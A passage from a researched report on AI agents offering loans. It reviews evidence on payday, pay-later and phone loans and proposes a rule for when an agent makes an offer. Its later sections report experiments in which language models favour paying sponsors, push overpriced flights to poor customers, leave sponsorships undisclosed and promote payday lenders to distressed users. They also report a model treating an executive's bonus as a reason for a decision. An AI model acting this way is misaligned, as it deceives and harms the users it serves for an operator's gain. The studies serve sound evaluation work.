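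The same study also has some of the best evidence that need isn't the whole explanation. Savers and people who usually had more than $400 in the bank also spent more. Cardholders, who could already borrow, shifted their spending towards the kinds of goods that BNPL covers. Di Maggio and colleagues call this a "liquidity flypaper effect", meaning that credit offered for shopping tends to go towards more shopping. They calculated that for a loan lasting a few weeks to make a rational person spend so much more, that person would have to care only 78% as much about next week as about this one, and so hardly at all about next year.

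The effect of the South African photograph supports the same conclusion, because who appears on the letter doesn't change whether the recipient needs the money. But the photograph changed the decision of fewer than one recipient in a hundred, so it is evidence that some borrowing depends on presentation, not that most of it does.

*Consumption Smoothing or Consumption Binging?*, a study of Brazil by Garber, Mian and colleagues, tested need in another way. It is reasonable to borrow now if you expect to earn more later, so the researchers estimated how much workers could expect their incomes to grow. From 2011, government banks had offered public employees loans repaid from their wages, and the employees' debt rose by 15 percentage points of their initial income. Expected pay rises could not explain the increase, which the researchers call "consumption binging". Their test doesn't cover every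 good reason to borrow, such as an emergency, but a wave of emergencies is unlikely to explain a rise that followed a lending programme.

Price also affects borrowing, as supporters of disclosure would expect. Gross and Souleles found that a 10% fall in a card's interest rate (from 20% to 18%, say) eventually raised the debt on it by about 13%. Less than half of that increase was debt moved from other cards. Among the South African borrowers, a 10% lower rate raised applications by only about 3%. Expensive lenders may therefore gain less from cutting their rates than from improving their letters.

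None of these studies can show how many borrowers belong to each group. Bord and colleagues built a model in which most unrequested increases go to people with self-control problems, but it assumes that such people exist and tend to carry more debt. The mix matters for policy because, in the model, requiring consent for each increase works well if tempted borrowers know their own weakness and less well if they don't. A rule against raising limits for people who carry debt works in both cases.

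### What an agent could add

The evidence is strongest for credit that people receive without having to accept it, because limit increases usually work that way in the United States and did in the Turkish experiment. The EU's Article 17 requires member states to ban this practice, though not all have done so yet. People must accept an agent's loan offer before they borrow, and those who decline have no new credit line to draw on later. The worker's agent would therefore probably add less debt per dollar offered than a higher limit does, although everyone who accepts borrows the full amount.

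Other differences would make an agent more effective than a bank's mailing. The South African lender sent its letters without knowing who would run short of money in the following weeks. If long deadlines worked because they covered more of the times when people ran short, an agent that can see a bank balance could get the same benefit by making its offer on a day when the customer is short. The BNPL evidence also suggests that demand for credit is higher in weeks of low pay. But some people who accept an offer when they are short of money would have found a loan anyway, so a high acceptance rate would not prove that the agent had increased borrowing.

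An agent would also tend to propose one loan for one amount, like the more successful version of the letter. The comparison is imperfect because the four examples in the longer version all came from the same lender. Even so, requiring an agent to list every available loan might reduce borrowing as well as help people find the cheapest one. The effect of mentioning a use for the money is harder to guess. Suggesting a use seems to have put people off in the letters, but those suggestions were generic, whereas an agent could name a specific bill the person has to pay, such as their electricity bill.

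An operator could also test which wording works. Bord and colleagues note that card companies already run large experiments to find the most profitable way of raising credit limits. They also found that at banks that mention AI more often in their annual reports, a larger share of customers' debt depends on limit increases. This is only a correlation, and how often a bank mentions AI is a poor measure of how much it uses it. An operator that judged its messages by sales alone would not learn whether the best-selling ones informed people or tempted them.

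These studies did not test a conversation, and Salvi and colleagues' chatbots affected only which book people chose. To find out whether an agent increases borrowing, researchers would need to take similar people who are about to run short of money and send some no message, some only a warning about the shortfall, and some the warning with a loan offer. Sending the offer to some people on the 1st and to others on the 14th would isolate the effect of timing. They would also have to count loans from every lender, or they would mistake a switch from a payday lender to a credit union for new debt.

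Suppose 20 of every 100 workers borrow after a warning alone, and 35 of every 100 borrow when the agent adds an offer. The offer has then produced 15 extra loans, and the choice between a ban and disclosure should depend on whether those 15 borrowers gain or lose. A fairly small trial could detect an effect that large, but smaller effects are much harder to detect. Bertrand and colleagues calculated that they would have needed more than 300,000 letters to detect a rise in applications from 7% to 7.3%. An operator with millions of users could easily run a trial of that size, but outside researchers would need its cooperation.

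## Whether the extra borrowing leaves people worse off

Some people borrow only because a lender offered them a loan they hadn't asked for. Whether that is a reason to stop the lender depends on how the loan affects them. Economists' studies of payday loans, small loans made by phone, and buy now, pay later (BNPL) credit have produced conflicting results. Payday loans seem to have left some American families behind on their rent, while loans at 200% a year helped South African workers keep their jobs.

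### How a loan becomes a trap

Because a renewal fee takes nothing off the debt, the worker in the running example can get out only by producing the full $207 at once. Suppose they can spare s dollars each payday. A renewal uses up $27 of that, and they can put the rest aside for the final payment. The number of renewals they need is

(207 − s) / (s − 27), rounded up.

A worker who can spare $60 a fortnight needs five renewals and pays $162 in fees, as in the earlier examples. With $50 to spare, they need seven renewals and pay $216, more than they borrowed. With $30, they need 59 renewals, take more than two years to repay the loan, and pay $1,620 in fees. Anyone who can spare $27 or less will never repay the loan without help. Losing a few hours' work each fortnight could therefore make an expensive loan nearly permanent.

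The rule that borrowers must repay everything at once accounts for about half of the $162. If the lender charged the same 15% a fortnight but let the worker pay $60 each payday, with interest only on what they still owed, the worker would clear the debt on the fifth payday and pay about $78 in interest.

Customers borrowed again within 30 days after more than 80% of American payday loans in 2011 and 2012, according to federal figures cited by Allcott, Kim and colleagues (2020) in *Are High-Interest Loans Predatory?* That percentage counts loans, so people who borrow all year are counted many times. *The Real Costs of Credit Access* (Melzer, 2011) reports that about a quarter of borrowers took out only one or two loans a year, but 30% took out at least 12. At a typical fee of $50 a loan, around 40% of borrowers paid at least $500 a year.

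Someone who borrows 12 times a year may be trapped, or may have had a dozen separate bills and thought the fee worth paying each time. To show that the first loan made them worse off, researchers need to know how they would have fared without it.

### Why hardship among borrowers proves little

*Do Payday Loans Cause Bankruptcy?* (Skiba and Tobacman, 2019) reports that applicants for payday loans in Texas filed for bankruptcy at more than 3.5 times the state's average rate. But their credit scores had, on average, been in the bottom quarter nationally for at least five years before they applied, so many would probably have gone bankrupt even if every lender had turned them down.

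BNPL raises the same problem. The Atlanta Fed's *Consumer Research Finds an Association between BNPL and Overdrafts* (2023) compared two studies. One found that people paid more overdraft fees after their first BNPL purchase, and the other found that people prone to overdraft fees were more likely to use BNPL. Losing shifts in March, for example, might lead a worker both to use BNPL and to overdraw their account in April.

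Comparing borrowers with non-borrowers can also make credit look better than it is. Lenders turn down applicants they expect to default, so borrowers may be doing better for reasons unrelated to the loan. Researchers therefore look for something that affects who can borrow but has little else to do with a person's finances, such as a state border, a credit-score cutoff or a random number.

### Families near a state border

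Melzer studied families earning $15,000 to $50,000 in Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York, which all banned payday loans. He compared families living within 25 miles of a state where payday lenders had opened with families living farther away. In surveys from 1997 to 2002, about 20% of families in this income range had trouble paying their mortgage, rent or utility bills. Living near the lenders raised that share by 5 percentage points, or about a quarter.

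Families near the border might have struggled for some other reason, so Melzer ran several checks. Living near the border made no difference to families too poor to qualify for payday loans, or to those with enough income to borrow more cheaply. Before lenders opened on the other side, the border areas had no more trouble with bills than other areas. The effect was also larger in counties where more people commuted to a state that allowed the loans. Families near lenders also put off medical care more often, but the evidence for this effect was weaker because some of the difference existed before the lenders arrived.

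The effect on bills seems surprisingly large for loans averaging $350. Melzer calculates that if about one family in ten borrowed, about 62% of borrowing households would need to have had trouble with bills to produce it. He suggests that banks' reactions may explain part of the effect, since other research had found higher fees for bounced checks where payday lenders operated. If so, the lenders' arrival may also have cost people money even if they never borrowed from them.

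Extra borrowing may also leave people other than the borrower worse off. In *Spillovers from Costly Credit*, Melzer (2018) found that low-income households near payday lenders claimed more food assistance and fell behind more often on child support. A borrower may therefore be content with a loan while repaying it with money owed in child support.

### Applicants just above a credit-score cutoff

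Skiba and Tobacman used a payday lender's records on 145,159 people who applied for loans in Texas between 2000 and 2004. The lender approved nearly everyone whose credit score was above a cutoff and rejected nearly everyone below it, so the researchers could compare similar applicants on either side. In the main comparison, being above the cutoff raised the share who filed for bankruptcy within a year by 2.3 percentage points, from a base of 1.9%.

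That more than doubles the rate, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Other versions of the analysis gave increases from 21% to 185%. When the researchers looked only at applicants very close to the cutoff, who should be the most alike, they had too few bankruptcies to estimate the effect precisely. In earlier work with Neil Bhutta, they used the same cutoff and found little effect on credit scores. Bankruptcy can also help someone who can't repay their debts, so a higher rate is a sign of distress but doesn't measure how much harm the loans did.

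A $300 loan also seems too small to bankrupt anyone by itself, and most of the approved borrowers whose court papers Skiba and Tobacman examined owed this lender nothing by the time they filed. The researchers think the fees could still have pushed households that were already struggling into bankruptcy. Filers had about $28,000 of other unsecured debt on average, and the payday fees would have added about 7% to their yearly interest costs.

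The estimates of later borrowing are more precise. Being approved for a first loan led customers to apply to the same lender about five more times within a year, and raised the fees they paid that lender by $298. The lender charged 18%, or about $48 on an average first loan near the cutoff, so one approval led to roughly six fees. By this measure, the worker's five renewals are about average for someone who barely qualifies.

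*How Do Payday Loans Affect Borrowers?* (2018) also used lenders' credit-score cutoffs, but in Britain. Later researchers count it among the studies that found easier credit worsened people's finances. Other American studies found benefits. According to Melzer's review, Adair Morse found that after natural disasters, fewer people lost their homes in places with payday lenders, and Jonathan Zinman found that people in Oregon felt worse about their finances after the state restricted the loans. The disaster result makes sense if the loans help most with a large, one-off expense that would cost far more if left unpaid.

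Smaller loans aren't necessarily safer. Anders and Skiba (2022) studied state caps on the size of online payday loans and found that larger loans may reduce credit problems. This may be because a loan that covers only part of a bill leaves the borrower with both a debt and a late fee.

### Pay-later plans and overdraft fees

BNPL usually charges no interest, so any harm has to come from something else, such as fees for missed payments. Plans typically collect payments automatically from the customer's bank account. If the worker split a $180 purchase into four payments of $45 and one bounced, the BNPL company might charge $7 and the bank about $35, based on the fees cited in *Buy Now Pay (Pain?) Later* (deHaan, Lourie and colleagues, 2022). That missed payment would cost about $42, compared with $27 for a payday loan repaid on time.

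DeHaan and colleagues used bank and card records from 2015 to 2021 to match about 572,000 new BNPL users with non-users who lived in the same state and had similar finances. In the year after their first BNPL purchase, users had 4% more overdraft charges than their matches, and paid 1.1% more in credit card interest and 2.3% more in card late fees. A lost job or another shock at the same time as the first purchase could still explain these differences.

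To reduce that problem, the researchers used a method similar to Di Maggio and colleagues', based on how often people had already shopped at stores that partnered with BNPL companies. The estimated effects were larger, with overdraft charges up 8.9% and card late fees up 8.4%. This method works only if those stores' regular customers weren't headed for financial trouble anyway. The results were similar when the researchers used shopping habits from at least six months before the first BNPL purchase, when people would have been less likely to change where they shopped because they expected a crisis.

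*The Hidden Costs of Clicking the "Buy Now, Pay Later" Button* (Kinni, 2024) puts the extra charges at about $176 a year for the average user and up to $252 for especially vulnerable users. DeHaan told Kinni that the average effect was relatively small but probably mattered to people living paycheck to paycheck. The study doesn't put a value on what people bought, so it can't show whether they were worse off overall. Someone who used BNPL to replace a broken fridge, for example, might consider the purchase worth $176 in extra charges.

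Many BNPL customers have several loans at once. In January 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau reported on loans from 2021 and 2022, finding that 63% of borrowers had held more than one loan at once at some point in a year and 33% had used more than one BNPL company. Late payment has become more common since then. In the Federal Reserve's household survey for 2024, 24% of BNPL users said they had paid late in the past year, up from 18% in the 2023 survey.

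BNPL companies have rarely reported their loans to credit bureaus, so a lender offering a fifth plan may not know about the other four. An agent with access to the customer's bank account could see all the payments due before payday and warn that another $45 payment would overdraw the account.

### South African loans that protected jobs

Random approval gives the cleanest comparison, because chance decides who gets the loan. For *Expanding Credit Access* (Karlan and Zinman, 2007), a South African lender identified 787 rejected applicants whom its staff considered close to acceptable. Loan officers received computer-generated instructions to approve 325 of them, chosen at random, and reject the rest. The officers approved only 53% of the 325, so Karlan and Zinman compared everyone selected for approval with everyone else, whether or not they got a loan. The effect on people who borrowed was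 probably about twice as large as the difference between these two groups.

The typical borrower received $127, about 40% of a month's gross income, at an APR of 200%, and owed about $187 in total on the standard terms of four equal monthly payments. Survey staff who knew nothing about the experiment interviewed 626 households six to twelve months later, after the loans had come due.

Applicants selected for approval were 11 percentage points more likely to be in work. They were also 5.8 points less likely to live in a household where someone had gone hungry in the past month. Across the whole sample, 14% reported such hunger. Their incomes were higher too, though the evidence for this was weaker. Every applicant had a job when they applied, so the loans probably helped people keep work rather than find it. Many borrowers spent the money on transport, and repairing a car or paying bus fares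 can help people get to work.

People selected for approval also reported somewhat more stress, although symptoms of depression fell among men, according to a summary by J-PAL, a research network that specialises in randomised trials. More than a quarter of the borrowers approved through the experiment didn't repay in full, so part of the benefit may have been money they never paid back.

Karlan and Zinman also looked for signs of a debt trap, which should eventually have led to more defaults and lower credit scores. They found no fall in scores after one year or after two. People selected for approval were about 7 or 8 percentage points more likely to have a score at all, and this lender was more likely to approve applicants who had one. But these loans had a fixed end date and four equal payments, and borrowers couldn't renew the debt by paying a fee, so the results can't show that payday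 renewals are harmless.

### Phone loans in Nigeria, Kenya and Malawi

*Instant Loans Can Lift Subjective Well-Being* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar experiment with a Nigerian lender that offers loans by phone. The lender automatically approved half of the 46,937 applicants in the trial unless it suspected fraud. The other half also had to pass its usual credit check. First loans averaged about $15, were due after 28 days and cost 15–22% a month, with no late fee.

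About three months later, automatic approval had raised well-being by 0.28 standard deviations among applicants who would have failed the credit check. Björkegren and colleagues consider this a large effect, even compared with cash grants, and most of it came from lower depression. They found no clear effect on income or on people's ability to cope with emergencies, and ruled out large effects in either direction. They surveyed only 1,618 people in the main sample, all of whom had answered a text message, so unhappy borrowers may have been less likely to take part. Three months is also too short to detect slowly growing debt, and 23% of borrowers had already defaulted at least once.

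Other researchers compared people just above and just below lenders' credit-score cutoffs in Kenya and Malawi. According to Björkegren and colleagues, the Kenyan study found small, mostly positive effects, especially on households' ability to withstand shocks, and the Malawian study found some evidence that borrowers felt better about their finances. The average loan was under $5 in both countries, and interest was 7.5% a month in Kenya and 10% in Malawi.

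The Malawian researchers also told some borrowers more about the loan's high fees and the risks of default, and demand went up. Clear information about costs evidently doesn't always make people borrow less, though supporters of disclosure might argue that people wanted the loan more once they understood it.

### What payday borrowers expect of themselves

A borrower who pays a $27 fee six times has made a mistake if they expected to pay it once, but may have decided that the loan was worth $162 if they expected all six fees. To find out which is more common, Allcott and colleagues surveyed 1,205 people as they took out payday loans at 41 shops in Indiana in early 2019. Each person estimated their chance of taking out another payday loan, from any lender, in the next eight weeks. The researchers then checked a statewide database that records every payday loan.

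The average borrower put the chance of borrowing again at 70%. In the comparison group, which had no reward for staying out of debt, 74% did. The researchers had asked 103 experts on payday lending and behavioural economics to predict the results, and on average the experts expected borrowers to underestimate the chance by 30 percentage points, not the actual 4.

Borrowers who had taken out three or fewer loans from the lender in the previous six months, about a quarter of the sample, underestimated their chance of borrowing again by 20 percentage points. More experienced customers were right on average, though some may have guessed far too high and others far too low. The Nigerian borrowers overestimated their chance. New applicants put their chance of borrowing from the lender in the next 30 days at 62%, but only 42% borrowed.

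Allcott and colleagues also tested whether people wanted help to stop. They offered borrowers a choice between a fixed sum and $100 that they would receive only if they took out no payday loans for eight weeks. Suppose a borrower expects a 70% chance of borrowing without the reward and 50% with it. They have a 50% chance of collecting $100, which is worth $50 on average. But to earn it, they would sometimes have to go without a loan they wanted. The researchers value that sacrifice at $10, because the borrower gives up loans in 20% of cases and those loans are worth $50 to them on average. The reward should therefore be worth

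$100 − $100 × (70% + 50%) / 2 = $40.

A borrower who would choose the reward over a guaranteed $45 must value something besides the money, presumably the push to stay out of debt. On average, people valued the reward about 30% more than this calculation implies. Their dislike of risk should have lowered the reward's value to them, so the 30% probably understates how much they wanted the push. When asked directly, 54% said they would "very much" like extra motivation to avoid payday debt.

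The researchers used these answers to build a model of self-control. In the model, borrowers count later costs and benefits at only 74–83% of their value, on top of ordinary impatience. They expect to count them at 76–87% in the future. The two ranges are close, so borrowers seem to know roughly how weak their self-control will be.

In the model, with loans limited to $500, payday loans give these borrowers 89–96% as much benefit as they would give someone with perfect self-control. Banning the loans therefore makes borrowers worse off. Limits on renewal help in some versions of the model because they make people repay faster, as borrowers want to in the long run. These results assume that those long-run wishes are the right measure of a person's interests. If the wish to have the money now counts equally, regulation looks worse.

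### What accurate forecasts mean for a ban

One argument for banning unprompted offers is that people accept them without foreseeing the renewals. The Indiana results weaken this argument considerably, at least for regular customers, who mostly know they will borrow again.

Borrowers' accurate forecasts do not weaken the argument from self-control. Many borrowers foresaw that they would borrow again and would have given up money for help in resisting. They have good reason not to want an agent to offer them a loan on the evening their money runs out. But people who know their own weakness can also protect themselves by switching loan offers off, or never switching them on. Accurate forecasts therefore support a permission rule at least as well as they support a ban.

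New borrowers, by contrast, underestimate how often they will come back, so they are less likely to see any need for protection. They are also the people most likely to start borrowing because of an unprompted offer, since regular customers already know where to get a payday loan. An agent could correct the underestimate by telling first-time borrowers how often people in their position borrow again. Allcott and colleagues cite an experiment by Marianne Bertrand and Adair Morse in which information about fees and repeat borrowing led first-time payday customers to borrow less.

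The model's result on bans doesn't establish whether unprompted offers should be banned. The model compares having payday loans with having none, but under a ban on unprompted offers the worker could still ask for the $180. The model also assumes that people already want the first loan, and everyone in the experiment had come to a shop to borrow, so they provide little evidence about someone who would have moved a bill if the agent hadn't mentioned a loan.

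The finding on renewals is easier to apply. A rule could let an agent help with a first loan but bar it from proposing a renewal. The agent could offer a repayment plan instead. A worker with $60 to spare each payday would save about $84 by repaying in instalments at the payday lender's own rate rather than renewing five times.

### Which loans do harm, and to whom

| Loan | Approximate APR | Repayment | Effect of access |
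|---|---|---|---|
| US payday loans near state borders (Melzer) | 390–520% for two weeks | One payment, often renewed | More trouble paying bills |
| Texas payday loans (Skiba and Tobacman) | 468% | One payment, often followed by new loans | More bankruptcies, size uncertain |
| US pay-later plans (deHaan and colleagues) | Usually 0%, plus late fees | Four payments in six weeks | More overdraft and card charges |
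| South African instalment loans (Karlan and Zinman) | 200% | Four monthly payments | More people in work, less hunger, perhaps more stress |
| Nigerian phone loans (Björkegren and colleagues) | 195–287% | One payment, no late fee | Better well-being, no clear change in income |

The two most expensive products in the table did the most harm, but price alone doesn't explain the results. Loans at 200% helped people in South Africa, while interest-free plans cost some Americans money. Repayment terms also seem to matter. The South African loans shrank with each payment, and the Nigerian lender charged no late fees. A payday borrower can pay fees for months without reducing the debt, and a BNPL customer can lose more to a bank's overdraft fee than to the BNPL company. The countries also differ in wages, welfare systems and where else people can borrow, so the comparison can't isolate any one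 of these causes.

Borrowing is riskiest for people with little money left after bills, particularly if they already have other debts or have never had a payday loan. It is most likely to help people with a one-off expense that protects their income. By this reading, a worker who needs a car to get to tomorrow's shift has a much better reason to borrow than one whose wages fall $180 short every month, because a loan can't fix a recurring shortfall.

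Nearly all of this evidence concerns access to credit rather than unprompted offers. The Texan, South African and Nigerian borrowers had applied for their loans, and the families in Melzer's study had to travel to another state to borrow. The BNPL evidence comes closest to unprompted offers, because the payment option appeared at shops people already used, and its average effect was a modest loss. People who borrow only because an agent suggests it may have less urgent needs than those who apply, and more of them will be first-time borrowers, so they could well fare worse than the people in these studies. But some will be workers who didn't know that a credit union would lend them $180 for $2, which is a much lower interest rate than on any of the cash loans studied here.

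## Whether an agent can be trained to offer only what serves the user

The same $180 loan can help one worker keep a job and leave another paying fees for months. An agent that offers only what serves the user would have to tell them apart and withhold the offer from the second, even if a lender was paying for it. Researchers have mostly tested whether models put a paying sponsor ahead of the user, and most models do.

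### Sponsored flights at twice the price

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, had 23 language models advise customers on a flight booking website. The system prompt, which contains the operator's instructions and is normally hidden from users, named three sponsoring airlines and asked the model to favor them, but didn't require it to. The model saw two similar flights, a sponsored one for $1,200 to $1,500 and an unsponsored one for $500 to $699, and had to suggest one. The researchers ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of customer.

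All but five of the models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. Rewording the instruction made no significant difference.

The prompt also described the customer, for example as a neurosurgeon or as a fast-food worker with an unpredictable schedule. On average, models recommended the sponsored flight in 64% of trials with wealthier customers and 49% with poorer ones. The gap was 57 percentage points for Google's Gemini 3 Pro and 2 points for Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus. When models reasoned before answering, they recommended the sponsored flight about 17 points more often to wealthier customers and about 9 points less often to poorer ones, though the decrease could be due to chance. With extended reasoning, Claude 4.5 Opus never recommended the sponsored flight to wealthier customers.

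Models still gave poorer customers some very bad advice. They recommended the more expensive flight in 21% of trials when the customer had only enough money for the cheaper one, and in 32% when the customer couldn't afford either. xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it to poorer customers in 93% of trials when it reasoned before answering.

Wu and colleagues also varied the customer's wealth and the commission, and fitted the results to a formula for the probability that a model recommends the sponsored flight:

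P = σ(α + β(c₁ − c₂)/w + γrc₂)

Here c₁ is the price of the cheaper flight, c₂ the price of the sponsored one, w the customer's wealth and r the commission rate, while σ converts the total into a probability. A high β means the model responds to how much the extra cost would hurt the customer, and a high γ means it responds to how much the company would earn. The remaining term, α, is the model's general tendency to favor the sponsor. Most models had a high α and some response to the customer's wealth, but raising the commission from 1% to 20% had no consistent effect. Cutting a payday lender's commission might therefore do little to protect users if the prompt still names the lender as a sponsor.

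In another variation, the researchers added an instruction to act only in the customer's best interests. Most models then recommended the sponsored flight less often, though many still did so sometimes. But OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommended it more often, in many cases more than 90% of the time. The paper doesn't explain this result, but the request to favor sponsors was still in the prompt, so the two instructions may have interfered with each other. Evidently, an operator can't rely on such an instruction without testing its effect.

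### Payday lenders as sponsors

In a second experiment, the customer had chosen the cheaper flight and asked the model to book it. Every model sometimes brought up the sponsored flight anyway. The researchers found no false statements about prices or flight times. But the prompt didn't tell the models to disclose the sponsorship, and they left it out about 65% of the time when they mentioned the sponsored flight.

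A third experiment closely resembles the worker's case. The system prompt named two American payday lenders, Advance America and SpeedyCash, and asked the model to promote them when it believed this was "necessary for the user's benefit". The simulated users had money problems. One was a few hundred dollars short on the rent, another needed insulin for a younger brother, and a third had gambled away their life savings. They all asked "What should I do?" and none asked for a loan, so naming a lender in reply was an unprompted offer.

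Nine of the ten models tested promoted the lenders in at least 60% of trials, while Claude 4.5 Opus almost never did. GPT-5.1 promoted them in 71% of trials, and some models reached 100% when they answered without much reasoning.

| Model | Recommended the expensive sponsored flight | Mentioned a sponsored flight unasked | Left out the sponsorship when mentioning it | Promoted a payday lender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
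| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 100% | 35–38% | At least 60% |
| Qwen 3 Next | 70% | 31–99% | 61–76% | At least 60% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 81–94% | 81–99% | 71% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 66–93% | 65–74% | At least 60% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% | 56–90% | 95–100% | 0–1% |

The ranges cover different reasoning settings and types of customer. Claude's results show that a model can receive this instruction and still not promote payday lenders. But the same model often mentioned sponsored flights to customers who hadn't asked about them, and hardly ever disclosed the sponsorship, so a good result with one product doesn't guarantee a good result with others.

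A near-zero score doesn't prove good judgment about loans either. The researchers counted every promotion of a payday lender as harmful, so a model that refused to mention expensive loans to anyone would score perfectly. But it wouldn't help a worker who needs a car for tomorrow's shift and can't borrow anywhere else in time. The score also doesn't distinguish a reply that leads with the payday loan from one that mentions it last, after several cheaper options.

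### Following instructions or favoring the sponsor

*ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights*, a post on the travel blog View from the Wing, objects that the flight experiment only shows that "LLMs follow instructions". No airline had paid anyone, and the researchers had asked the models to favor sponsors. The objection is fair if the results are taken as evidence of what ChatGPT or Claude does for its own users. It is weaker for the payday experiment, where the instruction applied only if the loan was necessary for the user's benefit. A model that followed that instruction carefully would have promoted the lenders much less often.

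The objection also matters less for agents that lenders or comparison sites build themselves. These companies write their own system prompts, which likely include requests to favor certain partners. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), a replication with twelve models, found that a short request from the user can remove the sponsor's advantage, but it treats harmful products as an exception.

The newest models in the flight experiment date from late 2025, and their developers have since released stronger ones. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (Li, 2026) reports a small test of a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol. Li told the model that a shopping platform would benefit if one product sold, but that the model should remain helpful. This changed none of 40 choices. The result is encouraging, but the model only wrote a question for the shopper, and a separate program call made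 the recommendation, so the test doesn't show whether GPT-6 Sol would promote a payday lender.

### A rule for deciding when to offer

Before developers can train an agent to make good offers, they need to define what a good offer is. One simple rule is to make an offer only if

pB − (1 − p)H > c,

where p is the chance that the product suits the person, B is the benefit if it does, H is the harm if it doesn't, and c is the cost of interrupting them. Rearranging gives the lowest acceptable chance of a good match:

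p > (c + H) / (B + H).

Suppose the worker would otherwise pay a $57 late fee. Someone who borrows $180 for a $27 fee and repays on time saves $30, so B is $30. Someone who renews five times pays $162 in fees to avoid the $57 late fee, and so loses $105. Adding $15 for stress and knock-on charges makes H $120. If the interruption costs $1, the agent should offer the loan only if p is above 121/150, or about 0.81.

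For the 4% savings account, B might be $100, most of the $117 of extra interest in a year. H might be $5, for the trouble of opening an account the saver doesn't use. The threshold is then 6/105, or about 0.06. The agent should mention the account even if it is fairly sure the saver won't benefit, because being wrong costs so little.

The rule doesn't favor savings products as such. The credit union's loan costs $2, so a worker who uses it to avoid the $57 fee gains $55. If a bad outcome costs $20, the threshold is 21/75, or 0.28. An account that locks up money the saver will soon need could have a much higher threshold than 0.06.

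More than one product can pass, so an agent should also compare them. At p = 0.85, the payday loan is worth $6.50 on average after subtracting the cost of the interruption, while the credit union's loan is worth $42.75. Asking the electricity company for a later due date might be worth more than either. If a rule required only that the payday loan be better than offering nothing, the agent could offer it and never mention the other options.

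The estimate of p has to be accurate too. An agent that is 85% confident that the payday loan suits a worker would offer it. If the loan suited only 75% of such workers, each offer would lose $8.50 on average. Developers would have to check the agent's confidence against what happened to borrowers, preferably separately for different groups. An agent could be right about workers in general but too optimistic about those who have never had a payday loan.

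### Who sets the numbers

An operator that earns money from loans has a reason to choose a low figure for H. If it assumed that no borrower renews the loan after the first payday and counted the harm as $30, the threshold would fall from 0.81 to about 0.52. The agent would then offer the loan to many more people, even though nobody had told it to favor the lender.

A regulator could require operators to base H on what similar borrowers actually paid, including renewals and overdraft fees. It could also set a minimum H for expensive credit. Users know better than a regulator how much an interruption bothers them and how strongly they want to avoid debt. A worker who says "stop me using payday loans" has in effect set H very high, and the operator shouldn't lower it because the worker seems likely to accept an offer.

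Deciding how much a dollar matters to someone who is poor is harder. Wu and colleagues' formula divides the cost of a flight by the customer's wealth, so the same extra cost counts for more if the customer has less money. But dividing both B and H by wealth wouldn't raise the loan's threshold, because their ratio would stay the same. Raising it would require giving losses more weight than gains, on the grounds that losing $120 could mean missed rent. Doubling the weight on harm raises the threshold to about 0.89. The choice of weight is a judgment about people's lives that better data alone can't settle.

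### When an assistant should speak first

Computer scientists faced versions of this problem long before chatbots. In 1999, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research described LookOut, a program that read a person's email and could help add meetings to their calendar. It estimated the chance that the person wanted help, then chose whichever had the highest expected value: doing nothing, asking, or acting. It also learned how long people usually took to read a message and waited before offering help.

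The middle option is attractive for a loan because an agent that isn't sure whether the worker wants to borrow could ask, and act only on a clear answer. But a question still interrupts the worker, and an agent can use it to sell. Mistakes also do much more harm with a loan than with a calendar entry, which the user can delete.

A warning is worth more on the 1st than on the 14th, because the worker still has time for cheaper remedies. On the evening of the 14th, the worker is more likely to accept a loan, but desperation does not raise p, the chance that they can repay on time.

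*Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026), a study of travel and daily activities, proposes two criteria for when a system should recommend something and when it should stay silent. The researchers tested these criteria in a simulation because nobody can observe what a particular user would have experienced without the recommendation. An operator could still learn whether financial offers help users on average by withholding them from a random tenth of eligible users, then comparing fees and missed bills across the two groups. The comparison would not show which individuals the offers helped.

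### What developers have promised

Developers can write down how a model should behave and then train it to follow the text. OpenAI publishes its Model Spec for this purpose. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a commitment to optimise responses "for user benefit and not revenue". The company also promises that in its own products, such as ChatGPT, it will "never use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity". On its advertising page, it tells users that "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you." An earlier summary, OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, lists "avoiding steering users with an agenda" among the aims.

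On a plain reading, these commitments would rule out a hidden instruction in ChatGPT to promote a payday lender. They protect users less when a lender builds its own agent on OpenAI's models, because the promise about system messages covers only OpenAI's products. Objectivity is a default that an explicit instruction can override, and OpenAI lets outside developers change many defaults. The red-line principles in the October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) are firmer and apply to every deployment, but they address severe harms such as acts of violence rather than $27 fees. OpenAI updated the document in August 2026. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describes changes concerning teenagers, false premises and a model's own limits, but none concerning advertising.

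Qiu and Mei report that Anthropic has gone further on advertising by promising that advertisers will not influence Claude's responses. Operators, the companies that build products on Claude, are a separate matter. Anthropic's *Claude’s new constitution* explains that the constitution covers how Claude should weigh the interests of Anthropic, operators and users. Under Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), operators may restrict what Claude does but may not turn it against its users. It is debatable whether a slightly slanted comparison of two loans breaks this rule. The constitution is also for "mainline, general-access Claude models", and Anthropic notes that some specialised models don't fully fit it. A model built to sell financial products could conceivably be one of them.

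Training doesn't always produce the behaviour a developer has written down. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Model Spec. Training may lag behind a new version of the spec, can't cover every situation, and can teach a model to give the right answer for the wrong reason. For example, a model could learn to avoid the words "payday loan" without learning why such loans are risky, and then recommend an equally expensive "salary advance".

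A rule against conflicts of interest also requires the model to recognise a conflict. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) found that models can mention an executive's bonus openly and treat it as a business reason for a decision. In one trial, a model worked out that cancelling a research programme would save $75,000, lift the company's income above a target and earn the chief executive a $250,000 bonus. It then moved on to the long-term implications. An agent might similarly disclose that a lender pays its operator and still count the payment in the loan's favour.

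### How rewarding acceptance teaches selling

Written principles usually influence a model through examples and ratings. In a common method, people or other models compare two replies and choose the better one, and training makes similar replies more likely. Raters may favor replies that agree with the user because they are pleasant to read.

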